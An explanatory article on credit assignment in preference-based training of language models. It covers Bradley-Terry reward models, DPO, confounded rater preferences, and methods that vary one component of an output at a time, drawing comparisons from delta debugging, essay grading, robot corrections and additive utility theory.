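# Locating credit in preference feedback by varying one component of an output at a time

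## Preference labels and the credit problem

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between its outputs. Developers use it for qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as a helpful tone or a sense of how much to explain. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as now one part of post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text prediction. The other main parts are fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

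RLHF is based on comparisons in which a person, the rater, reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The answers may differ in dozens of ways, and the choice doesn't show which of those differences led to the preference. The most direct way to find out is to build two outputs that differ in only one respect and ask for another comparison.

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that removes duplicates from a list and keeps the remaining items in order. The model writes two answers, A and B, each with an explanation, the code and a usage example. A's code uses a Python set to track the items it has already copied, so it stays fast on long lists. B's code searches the output list for every new item, so it slows down badly as the list grows. Both functions return the same result for ordinary items such as numbers and strings. Each explanation describes the code in its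 own answer. The rater picks A.

### From a choice to a trained model

The choice first goes into a reward model, a network that takes a request and an answer and returns a single number. In the usual design, as Xiao and Zhu (2025) describe it in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, a language model reads the request and the complete answer, and one extra layer turns its internal state at the last position into a score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

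P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the reward model gives answers A and B equal scores, it predicts a 50% chance that the rater will choose either one. If A scores 1 point higher, its chance is 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over many thousands of pairs, which raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected answer's.

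Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A reward model that ranks a pair wrongly can therefore correct the ranking by raising the winner's score or lowering the loser's. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) encountered this ambiguity in sequential decision tasks rather than in text. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, they had to add a term to the training loss to favour lowering the loser's score.

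Reinforcement learning comes next. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to new requests, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty if the policy drifts too far from the starting model.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on the fact that the policy already implies a reward. Up to a term that depends only on the request, the reward of an answer y to a request x is

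β log [ π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x) ]

where π is the policy, π_ref is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. The leftover term cancels in the difference between two answers, so one can put this expression straight into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the policy on the rater's choices. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger steps where the policy has the order wrong. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time. DPO therefore applies the same upward weight to every token of A, including the tokens of any sentence the rater disliked.

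### Two questions about credit

Credit is the share of a preference or reward assigned to a component of the output. A component can be a part that could be cut out and replaced, such as the code, or an attribute of the whole text, such as tone or length. "Credit assignment" is an old term in reinforcement learning, and in preference training it covers two questions that are easy to confuse: what made the rater choose one output over the other, and which of the policy's actions training should make more likely.

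Most technical work on credit assignment concerns the policy's actions. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on the problem and defines an action's credit as the expected reward after the action the policy took minus the expected reward after a stated alternative, given the same starting state and the same rules for what follows. The credit therefore depends on which alternative is chosen. Many training methods make no such comparison. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, gives every token in an answer the same advantage, which is crude but works tolerably for short outputs. A single shared advantage is much less informative when an agent takes 64 turns and 131,000 tokens to fix a software bug, the average in one set-up that Zhang cites.

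Records of past runs may not be enough to determine even the sign of an action's credit. An example adapted from Zhang's proof shows why. A hidden coin flip determines the situation. The agent happens to search the web on heads and answer from memory on tails, and every run succeeds. Searching deserves positive credit if answering from memory would have failed on heads, but negative credit if searching would have failed on tails. The log is identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires going back to the same state and trying the other action.

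*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) improves policy training without examining the rater's reasons. It divides the score that a reward model gives to a full answer among the answer's words, phrases or sentences. Cao and colleagues blank out some pieces, score what remains, and estimate how much each piece adds on average over all orders of putting the pieces back. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value, and the shares sum to the original score. Policies trained this way learned faster and reached higher reward scores than policies that received one score at the end. But Cao and colleagues also prove that the redistribution leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so if the reward model scores long answers too highly, the policy still learns to write long answers, and does so sooner.

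The policy's side of the problem is also arguably less pressing than it looks. Xiao and Zhu ask why a single reward at the end of an answer works at all, and note that standard algorithms carry it back to every earlier token through a running estimate of the final reward. They add that the quality of a passage often becomes clear only in the context of the whole answer. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) is more critical of the single score, describing it as a coarse signal that can destabilize training, but also notes that most remedies aim for ever denser rewards and leave open what size of unit makes sense. All of these methods take the reward as given, so they cannot correct a mistake about why the rater chose A.

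### What one label leaves open

"A is better" is a holistic label, a judgement of the whole output. If many raters see the pair and 73% choose A, then A leads by 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale. We assume for simplicity that the contributions of the three parts add up, though they may not, since the value of an explanation can depend on the code beside it. Many different combinations of contributions could then produce the same lead.

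| Possible account | Explanation | Code | Usage example | A's total lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the code matters | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Every part is a little better | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +1 |
| Much better code, worse explanation | −1 | +2 | 0 | +1 |

Every row predicts the same 73%. Asking another thousand raters about this pair would measure the total more precisely but would not determine the split, because there is one equation with three unknowns. If the last row is true, A's explanation is worse than B's, yet DPO on this pair still makes explanations like A's more likely.

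### Averaging over many comparisons

The standard solution is to train the reward model on many varied pairs. In another pair, the code may be equally good and only the explanations differ in quality. In a third, the better explanation may accompany the worse code. Each pair adds a constraint, and if the components vary independently, the reward model can learn how much each contributes to the preference on average.

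Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, model the pair of answers as a treatment, as in a medical trial, and the rater's choice as the outcome. Under this framing, predictions for unseen pairs are sound if some set of features captures everything in the texts that affects the choice, if every combination of those features appears in the data, and if no hidden factor influences both which texts a rater sees and what that rater prefers.

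Real answers often violate the condition on combinations. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of completeness and conciseness, which rarely occur together because a complete answer usually needs some elaboration. Length and accuracy can also be linked. If the more accurate answer in a dataset were always longer, and by a proportionate amount, a reward model that rewards accuracy and one that rewards length would fit the data equally well. The problem would appear only when the policy began to write long, wrong answers. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites work by Singhal and colleagues that found something close to this in practice, with reward models often favouring longer answers even when these were no more helpful.

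Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the damage in an experiment with artificial labels. They took answers from UltraFeedback, a dataset with scores for truthfulness and instruction following, and chose between them using a formula that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction following three quarters. The reward models were given only the texts and the resulting choices. They then varied how strongly the two qualities were correlated in the training pairs, and tested the models on new pairs with the same correlation and on pairs with the opposite correlation.

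With no correlation between the two scores in training, reward models were 69.3% accurate on pairs of the same kind and 64.5% accurate on reversed pairs, where guessing would score 50%. With a training correlation of 0.6, the figures were 67.8% and 59.7%, and at 0.9 they were 67.6% and 57.8%. Some of the gap exists without any correlation, but it roughly doubles as the correlation rises to 0.9. A developer who tested the reward model only on held-out pairs from the same source would see accuracy drop by less than two points. A correlation of 0.6 is not extreme, since the correlation between the two scores across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63.

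Unlimited data would still separate the two qualities as long as their correlation is imperfect, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar present their result as a problem of finite samples. In ordinary linear regression, for example, a correlation of ρ between two predictors multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − ρ²), which is about 1.6 at ρ = 0.6 and 5.3 at ρ = 0.9. Training a reward model is harder than fitting a regression because the model must also learn what the predictors are.

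Raters can cause a different kind of confounding. In many datasets, the person who writes the request also judges the answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask niche questions, receive answers full of jargon and tend to like them, so a reward model may learn that jargon is good for everyone. They simulated a case of this with comparisons in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When each group saw only its own type of request in training, all three reward-model designs scored just under 55% on the other type. Mixing the request types helped, and so did designs that separated the features of the text from the rater's objective.

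Better statistical methods can help with the credit problem, but they may not be enough to solve it. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that one can recover the features behind intended preferences from observed data, even without a measure of the misleading ones. The guarantee depends on assumptions about how hidden features generate the text, which are hard to check on real answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's improved designs did help, but they still conclude that changes to the model have inherent limits and that the way people collect preferences has to change.

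### Changing one component and asking again

The proposal is to break the correlations by changing one component at a time. In a one-component comparison, a researcher keeps answer A's code and usage example, replaces only the explanation, and asks the rater to choose between the original and the altered version. If everything else is the same, only the explanation can account for a preference, and the size of A's lead measures how much the explanation matters alongside that code. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting such pairs, and note that doing so requires models whose output one can steer along a single dimension.

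That requirement is serious because B's explanation describes a search that A's code does not perform. Pasting it into A unaltered would test this mismatch as well as the quality of the writing. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025), a study of reward models for images and text, goes further and calls it impractical to remove such correlations during annotation, and it adjusts the training procedure instead. This objection applies most strongly to cleaning an entire dataset, and less to adding some targeted pairs to an existing one.

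Another option is to leave both answers unchanged and ask the rater about one aspect, such as which explanation is clearer. The resulting per-aspect label records the rater's opinion of that component, and depends on the rater's ability to set the rest of the answer aside. It doesn't measure how far the component moves the overall choice. A rater who only wants to copy the code may find B's explanation clearer and give it no weight in choosing A. Another may choose A because of its confident tone and never think to mention tone when asked for reasons. Changing the component in the answer the rater sees measures its effect on the overall choice, whether or not the rater is aware of it.

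## Building outputs that differ in one component

To change one component of an answer, a researcher first has to decide where that component begins and ends. Suppose the code in answer A is

```python
def dedupe(items):
    seen = set()
    result = []
    for item in items:
        if item not in seen:
            seen.add(item)
            result.append(item)
    return result
```

and the code in answer B is

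```python
def unique(values):
    output = []
    for value in values:
        if value not in output:
            output.append(value)
    return output
```

Each block is a part because one can replace it without changing any character outside it, which a file comparison will confirm. An attribute, such as a friendly tone, has no such boundaries. Two texts can share a tone without sharing a sentence, and changing the tone means rewriting the text.

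If an answer y consists of segments s₁, …, s_k, varying part i means replacing s_i and keeping the other k − 1 segments unchanged. An attribute is a function a(y) of the whole text. Varying it means finding a text y′ for which a(y′) differs from a(y) while b(y′) = b(y) for every other attribute b that could affect the rater. Nobody can list all the b's, so control over an attribute is always approximate.

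Some components are easy to cut out but can't always be swapped on their own. One example is the last line of a worked solution, "so the answer is 12". If someone replaces the derivation with one from another output that arrives at 15, the old last line contradicts it, and neither original output contained that contradiction. The derivation and conclusion can be swapped separately only if both outputs reach the same result; otherwise they have to be swapped together.

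The variable name `seen` is an attribute because it occurs three times in A's code, not in a single stretch. It is unusually easy to change on its own, since an editing tool can rename every occurrence and running the program can confirm that its behaviour hasn't changed. If the explanation mentions the variable, it needs the new name too.

Whether a sentence makes an answer more complete depends on what else the answer contains. A's function crashes on a list of lists because a Python set cannot store a list, so a warning about this would make A more complete. The same warning would add nothing to an answer that already had it, and it would be wrong in B, whose function handles a list of lists. If raters prefer A with the warning, they may value completeness in general or just this piece of information.

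Length is harder to isolate because it is the sum of the lengths of all the parts, so adding to any part changes it. A researcher can compensate by cutting words elsewhere, but that changes a second part. Padding an output with empty phrases changes its length without changing its information, but also makes it wordier. In practice, researchers can keep differences in length small or estimate the effect of length separately.

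### Splicing a part of B into A

A splice combines components of two or more source outputs into a hybrid output. Suppose B's usage example calls `unique([3, 1, 3, 2])`. The call raises an error when pasted into A, because A's function has a different name. Changing the function name in the call fixes the error, and the rater can then compare A with a version of A that has B's example. The explanation and code are identical in both versions. Apart from that name, the replacement is text the model wrote, so the comparison concerns a difference that occurs in practice.

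B's explanation is harder to move into A, since it doesn't match A's code. An editor could correct it, but would have to rewrite its central sentence, and the hybrid would no longer contain B's explanation. The editor could instead leave the contradiction in, or move the explanation and the code together, but moving both makes it impossible to separate their effects.

Splicing needs little new writing, so most of the work is checking the hybrids and collecting judgements. Two answers with three interchangeable parts each give 2³ = 8 combinations, six of them new. With ten parts each, they give 1,022 new combinations.

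Software engineers have long used hybrids of this kind to find the cause of a crash. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) described delta debugging, which starts from an input that works and another that makes a program fail. An algorithm breaks the difference between them into small changes, applies some of these to the working input and runs the program, which can pass, fail or give an indeterminate result. In a worked example from Zeller's manuscript *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, eight changes separate the two inputs, and the failure requires three of them together. Any hybrid with only one or two of those three gives an indeterminate result. The algorithm still finds all three in 19 tests, out of 254 possible hybrids.

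This search would be harder with human raters. The method relies on a test that gives a definite result, but people disagree about which output is better, so each of those 19 tests would need a panel. A test harness can also flag an indeterminate result, whereas a rater who sees an explanation that contradicts the code will still pick one of the two outputs, and the label won't record the contradiction.

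General searches of the research literature found no study in which human raters judged hybrids made from parts of two sampled outputs, whether text, code or images. These searches could more easily have missed a study on code or images than one on text.

The closest studies vary the end of a text. *Dependency-based Mixture Language Models* (2022) had five people judge stories that shared their first four sentences and took the last sentence from one of two systems. Replacing the last sentence leaves no later text to repair. Each system also wrote its sentence for that particular beginning, which avoids the mismatch that makes splicing difficult. *MixCE* (2023) reports 945 human judgements of paragraphs with the same beginning and different continuations, and excludes pairs whose lengths differ by more than one sentence or 200 characters. Judgements like these show which system writes better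 continuations, but not which sentence made the difference.

### Editing a single span

A researcher can test a single claim in A without B, by editing that claim and leaving the rest of the text fixed. Suppose A's explanation ends with "This works for any list", which is false for a list of lists. Changing "any list" to "any list of hashable items" corrects the error, since an item is hashable in Python if a set can store it. The edit still changes more than accuracy, because it adds three words and a technical term, and a rater who prefers the original may just dislike the jargon. The main difficulty is that the editor needs the expertise to find the error and correct it. Developers can also use chains of such edits as training data.

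*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) automated the search for small edits to explain text classifiers. Given a film review that a classifier labels positive, the method looks for a small change that makes the label negative. It masks the words that most influence the classifier, and a second language model, given the target label, fills the gaps. A binary search between 0% and 55% of the text finds a share of masked words just large enough to flip the label.

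The method flipped every film review in the test, changing 17% of the words on average. When it masked random words instead, it had to change 26%. On a multiple-choice reading test, it succeeded in 92% of cases and changed 33% of the words. Editing a review of about 230 tokens took about 15 seconds.

Ross and colleagues edited the inputs to classifiers, and nobody rated the results as answers. Unlike a one-component comparison, their procedure keeps searching until the label flips, so the flip itself reveals little about how much any particular component usually matters. The useful evidence is where the edit falls and how large it is. Editing 17% of a 230-token review changes 30 or 40 words, which could easily affect several components at once.

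### Rewriting one attribute

To test the tone of A, a writer or a language model would rephrase all its prose in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the facts, the level of detail and the length the same. The code can stay unchanged, but rephrasing the prose can easily alter things that were meant to stay fixed, so the new version also has to be checked.

Essay-grading researchers did this with human raters in the 1970s. *Professors' Ratings of Language Use and Rhetorical Organizations in ESL Compositions* (Mendelsohn and Cumming, 1987) describes a 1979 experiment in which Freedman had researchers rewrite student essays to be stronger or weaker in content, organization, sentence structure and mechanics. Twelve raters judged 96 essays holistically, and content and organization influenced their judgements most.

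Mendelsohn and Cumming then ran a smaller experiment. They asked 26 university teachers of engineering, English literature and English as a second language (ESL) to rank eight essays by students whose first language wasn't English. Two essays were good in both language use and organization, two were poor in both, and four were good in only one of the two. Several months later, 24 of the teachers ranked the essays again, after the researchers had improved the organization of one essay and worsened that of another. The other six essays were unchanged. On average, the improved essay rose about one place and the worsened essay fell about one place.

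The improved essay was designed to have the same combination of qualities as the two best essays, but its average rank was 3.7, while theirs were 1.2 and 1.9. Either the rewrite didn't bring its organization up to their level, or the essays differed in ways that the two categories didn't capture. Comparing an essay with its own rewritten version removes much of the second problem, which is the main reason to rewrite essays.

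The experiment also gives a reason not to rely on asking raters what they value. After the first round, Mendelsohn and Cumming asked the teachers which criterion had mattered most. The answer matched the criterion implied by the teacher's own ranking in only about two thirds of the cases the researchers could classify, though there were only 21 such cases.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) applies rewriting to reward models. It generates a possible reason why a reward model preferred one answer, rewrites the answers accordingly, and scores the new versions with the same reward model. The rewrites preserve unrelated content, writing style and even existing errors as far as possible. Keeping the errors makes sense because fixing one would change the answer's accuracy along with the intended attribute. The procedure makes two complementary rewrites for each proposed reason and treats success on both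 as stronger evidence. Developers can also use similar rewrites to create training pairs by raising or lowering an attribute.

### Keeping the beginning and resampling the rest

A researcher can also keep A up to some point, delete the rest and let the model continue several times, rather than editing A. If the kept text is A's explanation, the model writes new code and a new usage example to go with it. The new text usually fits the old without repair. Because everything after the cut can change, the comparison measures a step together with its consequences.

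Resampling one component can also change the components after it, which matters most when the resampled component comes early. Suppose the model writes the explanation first and the researcher resamples from the start. Some of the new explanations will propose a list search, which will lead to slow code. If raters mark those answers down, the researcher will attribute the low ratings to the explanation, although the raters may have objected only to the code. That attribution is reasonable for deciding what the policy should do, because choosing that explanation did lead to slow code, but it is misleading for learning what raters value in an explanation.

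Reinforcement learning researchers call a return to an earlier point a reset. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, used resets to train language models on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. For each problem, the model writes four complete solutions from scratch. The training procedure then takes a failed solution, keeps the steps before a chosen point and samples four new continuations. Each continuation receives the advantage

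A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one continuation succeeds and three fail, the successful one gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58. The update applies only to the text after the shared beginning.

Samanta and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the point to reset to. Resetting to a random step worked about as well as ordinary GRPO, which uses a single shared advantage. The better method was to ask the model to find the first wrong step and then reset to just before it. This gave the best result on 7 of 10 benchmarks with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and on 6 of 10 with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. The OLMo model also reached the same pass rates on a set of coding problems two to three times faster. Some of the benchmark differences are well within the variation between training runs. On physics questions, for example,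 the Qwen model scored 45.5% with self-located resets and 39.8% with random ones, but the standard deviations over three runs were 11.8 and 13.0 points.

The choice of reset point matters because many steps have nothing to fix. Samanta and colleagues show this for an idealized algorithm. If a fraction p of the states the policy visits has real room for improvement, random resets need on the order of 1/p² times as many samples as resets aimed at those states, or about 100 times as many when p = 0.1. Real models choose reset points less accurately. Claude Opus 4.5 checked the resets on coding problems and found that about half kept only correct steps. At least one of four continuations succeeded 28.7% of the time after those resets, compared with 16.3% when the kept text already contained the error.

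All of this relies on rewards that a program can verify, and Samanta and colleagues leave the extension to other tasks open. With human raters, averaging out the random variation between continuations would be expensive because it takes many ratings. Two continuations can end differently even when the decision at the cut made no difference, because the model samples its words at random. If a decision changes the success rate by 10 percentage points, from around 50%, it takes about 200 continuations on each side to make that difference twice as large as its standard error. A 5-point difference takes about 800 on each side.

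*Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) reduces this variation by giving both branches the same random draws. If the two outcomes each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.8 cuts the variance to a fifth of what independent draws would give. A decision that makes no difference then tends to produce a tie, whereas with independent branches it can receive a credit of +1 or −1 by chance. In training experiments, the method assigned credit more accurately than VinePPO, which relies on independent continuations, and used 68% fewer extra tokens. If sharing the draws doesn't make the outcomes similar, ρ falls towards zero and the advantage disappears.

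*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) combines splicing with resampling. It replaces a chosen set of steps in a recorded run with a baseline policy's choices, and reuses the recorded steps while the new run stays in the same state as the old one. Once the states differ, the original policy chooses new steps and a simulator computes the results. The resulting run has no contradictions to repair, but its later steps may be entirely new.

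### How large a component should be

Varying a smaller component gives a more specific answer, but the effect is usually smaller and takes more judgements to detect. If a component gives its output a lead of 1 on the Bradley-Terry scale, that output wins 73% of comparisons, and about 19 independent judgements are enough to put that rate two standard errors above 50%. With a lead of 0.3, the output wins 57%, and reaching the same threshold takes about 180 judgements. Halving a small effect roughly quadruples the number of judgements needed.

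Very small pieces also make poor replacements, because they rarely mean much out of context. Samanta and colleagues considered single tokens too fine for assigning credit from one final reward, and noted that boundaries imposed from outside can leave a segment incomplete. In their method, the model marks the end of each reasoning step as it writes, producing about 17 steps per solution on the coding problems. Cutting a solution at one of these boundaries leaves a beginning that the model could have written itself.

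When nobody knows where the important difference lies, a search can start with large components and split them into smaller ones. Delta debugging first tests the two halves of the difference. If one half reproduces the failure, the algorithm splits that half again. If neither does, it divides the difference into quarters and tests each one, as well as what remains without it. In a case study on the Mozilla web browser, Zeller's program took a total of 139 test runs to reduce 896 lines of HTML to the single line that caused a crash, and 95 user actions to three.

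A similar search on preferences would splice half of B into A and continue with whichever half changed the raters' preference. This would work well if one component accounted for most of the preference. But if an explanation helps only when the matching code is beside it, separating them might make each half appear to have no effect. A sensible rule is therefore to use the smallest component that one can replace without changing the text around it. In the running example, the usage example would be one component, and the explanation and code together would be another.

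### Correcting robots one feature at a time

Robotics researchers worked on a version of this problem before it became prominent in language models. If a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee too high above a table, a person might push the arm down and tilt the cup in the process. The robot should learn to stay closer to the table, but not that the person likes tilted cups.

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, brought together and extended conference papers from 2017 and 2018 on such corrections. They describe a path ξ by its features Φ(ξ), such as its length, the cup's distance from the table and the cup's angle. The reward is a weighted sum of these, θ · Φ(ξ), and the robot has to learn the weights θ. It turns each push into a corrected path ξ_h by bending its planned path ξ_r in the direction of the force. The basic update is

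θ_new = θ_old + α [Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r)]

where α sets the size of the step. If the push changes the table feature by 0.4 and the cup feature by 0.1, this rule changes both weights. The one-at-a-time rule assumes that the person means to correct a single feature at any moment, so it keeps the largest change, 0.4, and sets the other to zero. A person can still correct the cup's angle a moment later.

The two paths still differ in several features, so this isn't strictly a one-component comparison. The rule controls how the robot interprets the difference, and if the largest change wasn't the intended one, the robot learns the wrong thing. In a simulation with a clumsy user who tended to pull the cup towards their own body, the one-at-a-time robot needed corrections at 3.56 time steps on average, compared with 5.24 for the robot that updated every weight.

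The results with real people were more mixed. Twelve participants corrected a robot arm under both rules, after seeing the path the researchers wanted it to follow. When the weights for table distance and cup angle were both wrong, the robot learned clearly more accurate weights under the one-at-a-time rule. When only the table weight was wrong, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the rules. The one-at-a-time rule protected the cup weight, which was already right, but was worse at fixing the table weight. This is probably because some pushes changed the cup's angle more than its height, so the rule discarded the useful part of the correction.

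On both tasks, the one-at-a-time robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt less need to undo things it had learned. But their corrections didn't take less time or force.

The assumption behind the rule fails when corrections depend on each other. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021), nine people redirected two robot arms carrying a grocery bag between them. A person could push only one arm at a time, so the first push squeezed or stretched the bag and the second restored its shape. A robot that learns from the first push alone would infer that the bag's shape doesn't matter.

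With three possible objectives, the method that treated pushes as independent identified the right one 31% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Using only the final path gave 53%, and using the whole sequence of pushes gave 82%. Exchanging the explanation and code of answer A one at a time creates a similar problem, because the intermediate hybrid contradicts itself even if both complete versions are fine.

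When a person corrects a robot's path, the correction also provides a comparison between two paths with the same beginning. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) analysed 876 corrections from 120 people. It treats the person's continuation after the intervention as better than the one the robot had planned, but doesn't assume it is the best possible. These pairs were particularly useful for inferring the person's goal, but they don't show which feature of the new path made it better.

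### Editing the scene around the robot

In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (October 2026), Ngui, McBeth and Amato proposed getting this control from the correction itself. The robot replays the same motion while a person moves the objects around it until the motion becomes acceptable. Suppose the arm passes over a laptop with a cup beside it. Dragging the arm away from the laptop also takes it away from the cup, lengthens the path and changes the arm's posture. Moving the laptop instead leaves the motion and the cup's position unchanged.

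In simulated tests of this scene, all the models that learned from arm corrections assigned a high cost to the area around both objects, and none learned that the laptop was the object to avoid. With scene edits, a model that received the arm's position relative to each object learned a cost map close to the correct one. Two models based on graph networks, which have to infer these relations, assigned a high cost to too wide an area. An older method, whose inputs described the scene in less detail, couldn't connect the cost to the laptop. Changing one component therefore helps only if the learner can represent that component.

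When a person edits a scene, it is easier to tell which object mattered to them than why. Moving the laptop changes its distance from the arm, the cup and the edge of the table, and any of these could have been the person's concern. The system runs in extended reality, so users can also change an object's attributes, for instance by replacing an empty cup with a full one in the same position. This controls an attribute much more tightly than rewriting a paragraph does. Ngui and colleagues produced all the example edits themselves and have not yet tested how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene.

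## What a single swap measures, and how components interact

Once a researcher has built two outputs that differ in one component, raters' choices between them show how much that component matters in that setting. Let r be the reward of an output on the Bradley-Terry scale, where a lead of 1 means winning 73% of comparisons. If component k comes from answer A in one output and from answer B in the other, the effect of the swap is

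r(a_k, rest) − r(b_k, rest)

where "rest" stands for everything the two outputs share. Both terms contain the rest, so the effect can change when the rest changes.

The effect also depends on the replacement. Suppose answer A has a reward of 3 with its own explanation, 1 with B's explanation, and 2.8 with a third explanation written for the same code. A's explanation adds 2 compared with B's but only 0.2 compared with the third. Deleting the explanation could give a different figure. A figure for the explanation's effect is therefore incomplete unless it comes with the replacement used and the rest of the answer.

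A win rate also pools many people. If 73% of raters choose A, all the raters may mildly prefer A but sometimes pick B, or 73% may firmly prefer A while the rest firmly prefer B. The formula gives a lead of 1 in both cases.

### Two parts that belong together

Take the explanation and the code from answers A and B, and ignore the usage examples for now. There are four possible outputs, with these invented rewards:

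| | A's code | B's code |
|---|---|---|
| A's explanation | 3 | 0 |
| B's explanation | 1 | 2 |

The two hybrids score lowest because their explanations don't match their code.

A's reward is 1 higher than B's. To find out why, a researcher could start from B and turn it into A one part at a time. Swapping in the explanation first lowers the reward from 2 to 0, and swapping in the code then raises it to 3, so the explanation gets −2 and the code gets +3. In the other order, the code lowers the reward from 2 to 1 and the explanation then raises it to 3, so the code gets −1 and the explanation gets +2. The changes add up to +1 in both orders, but which part gets the positive credit depends on the order.

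Testing each swap only on B would be worse still. Each of A's parts makes B worse, by 2 and by 1, so adding the two effects predicts that A is worse than B by 3. In fact A is better by 1. The gap of 4 between the prediction and the truth is the interaction effect:

r(a, a) − r(a, b) − r(b, a) + r(b, b) = 3 − 0 − 1 + 2 = 4

where the first letter in each bracket gives the source of the explanation and the second the source of the code. The same number is the effect of A's explanation beside A's code, which is +2, minus its effect beside B's code, which is −2. Two comparisons are therefore enough to estimate it. In the first, A should beat the version of itself with B's explanation 88% of the time. In the second, B with A's explanation should beat the original B only 12% of the time.

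### When effects add up

This problem does not arise if the reward is a sum with one term for each component, r = u₁(x₁) + … + u_n(x_n). The defining property of such an additive model is that changing one component has the same effect whatever the others are (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2016, *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models*). A researcher could then measure each swap once, in any output, and add up the results.

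Utility theory, which studies how to represent preferences by numbers, has worked out which patterns of choice justify this. The mildest condition, weak independence, requires that if one version of a component is better in one setting, it is never worse in another. A researcher needs only this condition to apply the direction of a single swap to other outputs. The table above violates it, and so do the preferences of the many people who like red wine with meat and white with fish.

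Preferential independence is stricter than weak independence because it covers groups of components as well as single ones. It requires that a choice between two options never depends on the components they have in common. Grabisch and Labreuche show how it can fail with the example of a school that cares most about science and compares students by their marks in mathematics, physics and languages. The school prefers a student with marks of (40, 90, 60) to one with (40, 60, 90), because a student who is weak in mathematics should at least be good at physics. But it prefers (80, 60, 90) to (80, 90, 60), because the mathematics mark already shows scientific ability. Weak independence holds, since a higher mark is better in every subject, but preferential independence fails because the trade-off between physics and languages depends on the mathematics mark.

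With three or more components, and under some technical conditions, an additive formula can reproduce a person's ranking if and only if every group of components is preferentially independent of the rest. Debreu proved this in 1960, and Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook made it a standard tool. The theorem covers only the ranking, but Smith and Dyer (2021) point out in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* that practitioners often also add up improvements that people have judged separately. Their article grew out of a disagreement about a US Air Force model that combined scores on 134 attributes.

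Adding up improvements also requires difference independence, which means an improvement in one component is equally large whatever the others are. In Smith and Dyer's counterexample, a person values a life at its quality times the square root of its remaining years, with consumption held fixed. Raising the quality from 0.5 to 1 adds 1 unit of value to a life of 4 years and 2.5 units to a life of 25 years. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so an additive formula can still rank every pair of lives correctly. But if an analyst asks which quality lies halfway between 0.2 and 1, the person will naturally answer 0.6, whereas the halfway point in the correct additive formula is 0.447. A formula built from answers like this can rank some lives wrongly.

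Answers to coding questions could easily behave the same way. Replacing a vague explanation with a clear one may improve an answer whatever its code, but by much more if the code works than if it crashes. Measuring the swap in one answer would then show which explanation is better in other answers, but not by how much.

The example of health also shows that the size of an interaction depends on the scale. Rewards of 8, 4, 2 and 1 for the four combinations give an interaction of 8 − 4 − 2 + 1 = 3. Taking base-2 logarithms changes the rewards to 3, 2, 1 and 0, which keeps the ranking but gives an interaction of zero. In preference training, the scale comes from the assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model. An interaction that reverses the direction of a swap, like the one between the explanation and the code, remains under any change of scale that keeps the ranking.

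### Letting some components depend on each other

Fishburn proposed a compromise in 1967, now known as generalized additive independence. It adds up scores for groups of components, which may overlap. For a coding answer, the reward might be

r = u₁(explanation, code) + u₂(code, usage example)

This allows the explanation and the usage example each to clash with the code, but rules out any direct interaction between them.

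According to *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012), the model requires a person to be indifferent between two gambles whenever each group of components has the same distribution in both. If every group contains just one component, this is the condition for ordinary additivity, and the scores in the table violate it badly. Suppose one policy writes A or B with equal probability, and another writes one of the two mismatched hybrids with equal probability. Each explanation and each piece of code appears half the time under both policies, so any additive reward would give the two policies the same average score, but their true averages are 2.5 and 0.5, respectively. Reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, so an additive reward would give the policy no reason to keep matching parts together.

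Fishburn's model can save a lot of testing. If the explanation shares a group only with the code, its effect depends only on the code. A researcher needs to test the explanation with each version of the code, but can use any usage example. Braziunas and Boutilier used this property to ask people about a few components at a time, and tried the method on a problem with 26 variables.

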